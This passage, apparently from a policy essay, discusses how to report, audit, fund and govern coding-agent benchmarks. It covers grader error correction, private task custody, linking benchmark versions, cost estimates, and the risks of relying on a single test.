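The record has two intervals because readers will use the score for two purposes. The narrow interval suits a developer who wants to know whether a harness change helped on the same tasks, and the wide one suits a buyer with their own tasks.

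The grader's error rates come from expert review of a random sample of this agent's attempts. Suppose the experts read 100 attempts that passed and found four wrong solutions, then read 100 attempts that scored zero and found nine correct ones. The estimated share of attempts that truly succeeded is

0.572 × 0.96 + 0.428 × 0.09 = 0.588, or 58.8%

Wrong solutions make up the other 41.2% of attempts. The tests accepted 0.572 × 0.04 = 2.3% of all attempts in error, so the false-acceptance rate is 2.3 / 41.2, or about 5.5%. The false-rejection rate is 0.428 × 0.09 / 0.588, or about 6.6%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel here. With only 200 attempts reviewed, the correction has a margin of error of about three points, which is small enough to reveal a badly biased grader but too large to rank agents with similar scores.

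The results by type of work are even less precise. The score for restructuring is based on 50 tasks and has a margin of error of about 12 points. That is precise enough to show that the agent is weaker at restructuring than at fixing bugs, but not to rank agents whose scores differ by five points.

Evaluators will sometimes have to depart from the standard. When they do, estimating the likely effect on scores is more useful than only disclosing the change. Epoch AI, for example, leaves 16 tasks out of its SWE-bench Verified runs. It calculates that leaving them out would have changed GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%, and that the difference could be at most 3.2 points.

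A record with this many fields may put off small teams. Requiring only a few would help: task set, model, harness, effort, network access, attempts and who ran the test. Evaluators could mark any other field they skip as "not disclosed", which is quick and lets readers see what is missing.

### Private tasks and outside checks

Outsiders can't check secret tasks for faults, and publishing a few examples is not enough to reassure them. If auditors check 40 tasks drawn at random from a large set and find four faulty, the fault rate for the whole set could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%.

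A workable compromise is for the custodian to publish a random sample of the tasks, let outside auditors read the rest under a confidentiality agreement, and release everything when it retires the set. If it also publishes a hash of the complete set on the first day, anyone can later confirm that nobody has altered the tasks. A gap between an agent's scores on the public and private parts would also be a warning of contamination.

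Organisations already do some of this. Artificial Analysis runs Cognition's unreleased FrontierCode tasks itself, so at least one company besides Cognition has handled them. Epoch AI publishes full records of many of its runs behind a test that blocks bots, which reduces the risk of the records ending up in training data. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it shows models' work only on the ten public questions.

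For an agent to attempt even a private task, the task's text must be sent to the company that hosts the model, which has a stake in the score and could keep the text. The custodian therefore needs either a contract that forbids the company from storing the tasks or training on them, or permission to run the model on its own machines, which few developers of leading models would give.

### New tasks and a continuous trend

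Replacing tasks keeps a benchmark fresh, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. If only the grader changes, evaluators can keep scores comparable by regrading saved output from old attempts, without running the agents again. Artificial Analysis did this when Terminal-Bench moved from version 4.0 to 4.1, which had the same tasks but new graders.

New tasks require a link between the versions. The usual method in educational testing is to carry some questions over from one exam to the next. Suppose version 2 of a benchmark keeps 50 of the tasks from version 1, and that two agents have these invented scores:

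| | Whole of version 1 | Whole of version 2 | The 50 shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 60% | – | 50% |
| Newer agent | – | 48% | 62% |

The newer agent has the lower headline score, but it does 12 points better on the tasks both attempted. An S-shaped curve like the one behind Epoch AI's index can be used to estimate the older agent's score on version 2. In log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), the newer agent leads by 0.49 on the shared tasks. Its 48% on version 2 is −0.08 in log-odds, so the older agent should be at −0.57, or a score of about 36%. This calculation assumes the log-odds gap between the agents is the same on new tasks as on shared ones.

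The link's reliability depends on the shared tasks. With 50 of them and five attempts at each, the 12-point gap has a margin of error of about nine points if the two agents' pass rates correlate at 0.8 across tasks. The shared tasks are also the most likely to have leaked, because they are older. If new models gain much more on them than on the fresh tasks, the evaluator should suspect contamination. Running a few older agents on the whole new version would give a second link that doesn't rely on the shared tasks. Epoch AI did something similar in February 2026, when it upgraded the harness, environments and limits of its SWE-bench runs and re-evaluated key models. Scores rose significantly, so its default chart now shows only results from the new version.

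### Realistic and repeatable grading

A fixed set of tests usually gives the same patch the same verdict. A maintainer's judgment is closer to what users need but less consistent. Maintainers reviewing for METR accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had merged. Judge models fall between the two. For questions about a codebase, Artificial Analysis has its judge vote five times on each criterion. If each vote were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five would be right 99% of the time. Repeated voting reduces random error, but the votes all come from one model, so it doesn't correct that model's misunderstandings or biases.

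Better tests can make repeatable grading more realistic. Gorinova and colleagues suggest replacing tests based on one reference solution with tests that accept many designs. A property test, for instance, checks a rule that every correct program must obey, such as that a sorted list contains the same items as the original. They also suggest that benchmark makers declare which behaviours a task requires and which merely happen to occur in the reference solution. Confusing the two caused many of the false rejections in SWE-bench.

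The evaluator can automatically grade every attempt on the qualities that tests can't check, and have experts grade a random sample, as in the sample record. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends validating automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample. Keeping every finished patch lets later evaluators apply a better grader to old work.

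### Breadth and cost

A benchmark that covers many kinds of work needs many tasks, and each one costs money to write. Repeated attempts at existing tasks are cheaper but less informative. Let V be the variance of an agent's pass rates across tasks and W the average variance within a task. If a task costs T to write and an attempt costs A, the number of attempts per task that gives the narrowest margin for a fixed budget is

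k = √( (W × T) / (V × A) )

The sample record uses assumed values of V = 0.16 and W = 0.085, and an attempt costs $3.10. Writing a task costs $4,000, at Cognition's 40 hours per task and an assumed $100 an hour. If 50 agents attempt the task before it retires, each agent's share is $80 and k is 3.7, or about four attempts per task. If the task leaks after ten agents have used it, the share rises to $400 and k to 8.3. An evaluator should therefore run more attempts per task when fewer agents will use the task before it retires.

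The formula applies to the overall average, so a benchmark that reports several kinds of work separately needs enough tasks in each. A limited budget may cover two or three kinds well but not ten. A small organisation could specialise in one kind and leave the others to someone else, provided they all use the same reporting format.

### Common and native harnesses

To find out how much a model can do, Epoch AI recommends running it in leading products such as Claude Code instead of a common harness. A standard could require the common harness for the main score and the developer's own harness for a fixed quarter of the tasks. That would increase the cost of running the test by about a quarter, while running every task in both harnesses would double it.

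With 50 tasks and five attempts at each, the difference between the two harnesses would have a margin of error of roughly nine points. That is precise enough to detect a drop like the 23 points Mistral-Medium-3.5 lost on SWE-bench Verified when it had only a command line. The three-point difference in the sample record could easily be due to chance, so it is not strong evidence that CommonHarness lowers Model X's score.

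This compromise works for most comparisons between models, but not for a safety team that needs to know the most an agent can achieve. For that purpose, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would let evaluators improve prompts over successive runs, as long as they document each change and its effect. Scores obtained this way belong in a separate column, because otherwise a model could rank higher just because an evaluator put more work into its prompts.

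### Who would run it and pay for it

Most organisations that make or run coding benchmarks have something to sell. Cognition and Cursor sell coding agents, Datacurve and Scale AI sell data to the companies whose models they test, and model developers sell the models. Their benchmarks can still be fair, as Cognition's revision of FrontierCode suggests, but buyers shouldn't have to depend on sellers to be fair.

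Epoch AI is further removed from sales because it pays for its benchmarking mainly through philanthropic grants and donations. It discloses that some projects were commissioned or had dedicated grants. But grants can run out, and a client that commissions a benchmark may have its own models in the ranking.

A public body could hold the tasks. The obvious American candidate is the NIST centre, formerly CAISI, that drafted AI 800-2. Now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it has a remit that includes voluntary standards, agreements with developers and evaluators, and tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security. It also works with companies on benchmarks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, a test of chemistry risks meant to help government agencies. Such partnerships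 bring in expertise, but the benchmark's maker may still sell services to the companies being tested.

A benchmark like the invented one would cost little by the industry's standards. The next table estimates its yearly cost, assuming that 50 agents are tested a year and human work costs $100 an hour.

| Work | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing half of the 200 tasks | 4,000 hours | $400,000 |
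| Running 50 agents | 50,000 attempts at $3.10 | $155,000 |
| Expert review of 200 attempts per agent | 3,333 hours at 20 minutes each | $333,000 |

The total is about $890,000, or $18,000 per agent, and more than four-fifths of it goes to people. Harder tasks would cost more to run. Computing for 50 agents would cost about $710,000 at roughly $14 per attempt, which is what Claude Opus 5.5 cost on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

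Ideally, the benchmark's maker, the organisation that runs it and the auditors would be separate. Developers could pay the same fee whatever the result, and grants could cover open models whose makers can't afford it. All developers would have to agree in advance to publication, because if they could suppress bad scores, the published results would be as selective as those in a company's own announcement.

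Nobody can force developers to take part, but buyers have some leverage. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Governments are large buyers too, and NIST lists an agreement under which the centre supports AI evaluation for federal purchases of AI tools. If such buyers asked for a complete record before signing a contract, developers would have a commercial reason to provide one.

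### The danger of a single target

Even an independent and well-funded benchmark may be a bad idea if everyone depends on it. Developers will train for the score that decides sales, so scores will rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure. Any flaw will also mislead every reader in the same way. SWE-bench Verified is a precedent, since OpenAI gave it up 18 months after publishing it. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after five months because of flawed tasks.

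Defenders of a single test have some good answers. Both of those benchmarks used public tasks from old pull requests, whereas a new standard could use private tasks, with regular replacements and paid review before anyone relied on them. Widely used tests also get more scrutiny. SWE-bench Verified has had at least three separate audits, while many smaller benchmarks have had none. Developers already train for popular benchmarks, but a compulsory test would stop them from announcing only the ones they win.

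Keeping tasks private stops developers from training on the answers, but not from training on thousands of similar tasks. If the standard consists mostly of bug fixes, agents will get better at bug fixes, and their scores will become a worse guide to how well they do other work. Scrutiny eventually finds a test's flaws, but until then, readers with only one test can't check its results against another's. The rankings of seven agents on DeepSWE and Real-SWE are almost independent, which lets a reader see that one of the tests may be unsuitable, or that the two measure different things.

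Several tests also dilute each other's errors. Suppose the faults in a benchmark typically shift the measured gap between two agents by five points, in a direction that varies from one benchmark to another. If the faults in any two benchmarks have a correlation of r, the typical error in the average of m benchmarks is

5 × √( r + (1 − r) / m )

The error falls to 2.5 points with four unrelated benchmarks, but only to 4.0 if the benchmarks' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Four benchmarks that all take their tests from merged pull requests would probably be closer to the second case, because they can go wrong in the same way. A good set would therefore vary the source of the tasks and the grading method, for example by combining hidden tests on newly written tasks, maintainers' criteria on open-source changes, and expert review of work in private business code.

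### Several tests under one format

Several organisations could build tests for different kinds of work, rather than share a single test, and all publish the same record. A company that maintains old business software could look mainly at one test, and a safety team at another. This arrangement fits the preference for tailored assessments in NIST's draft AI 200-2, and the common format would keep the results readable to outsiders.

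A shared format alone would not stop companies from publishing only their best results. The standard could prevent this by requiring every agent that enters to run on every test, and the evaluators to publish all the results together. The evaluators would also have to name the tests before the developer sees any scores. The developers of two equally able agents could then no longer each advertise only the three benchmarks out of ten on which their agent happened to lead.

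Maintaining several benchmarks takes more work than maintaining one, because each needs its own writers, reviewers and replacement tasks. Readers also get several scores, and some will average them with weights that don't fit anyone's needs. Testing every agent on all of them would at least mean that the averages cover the same benchmarks.
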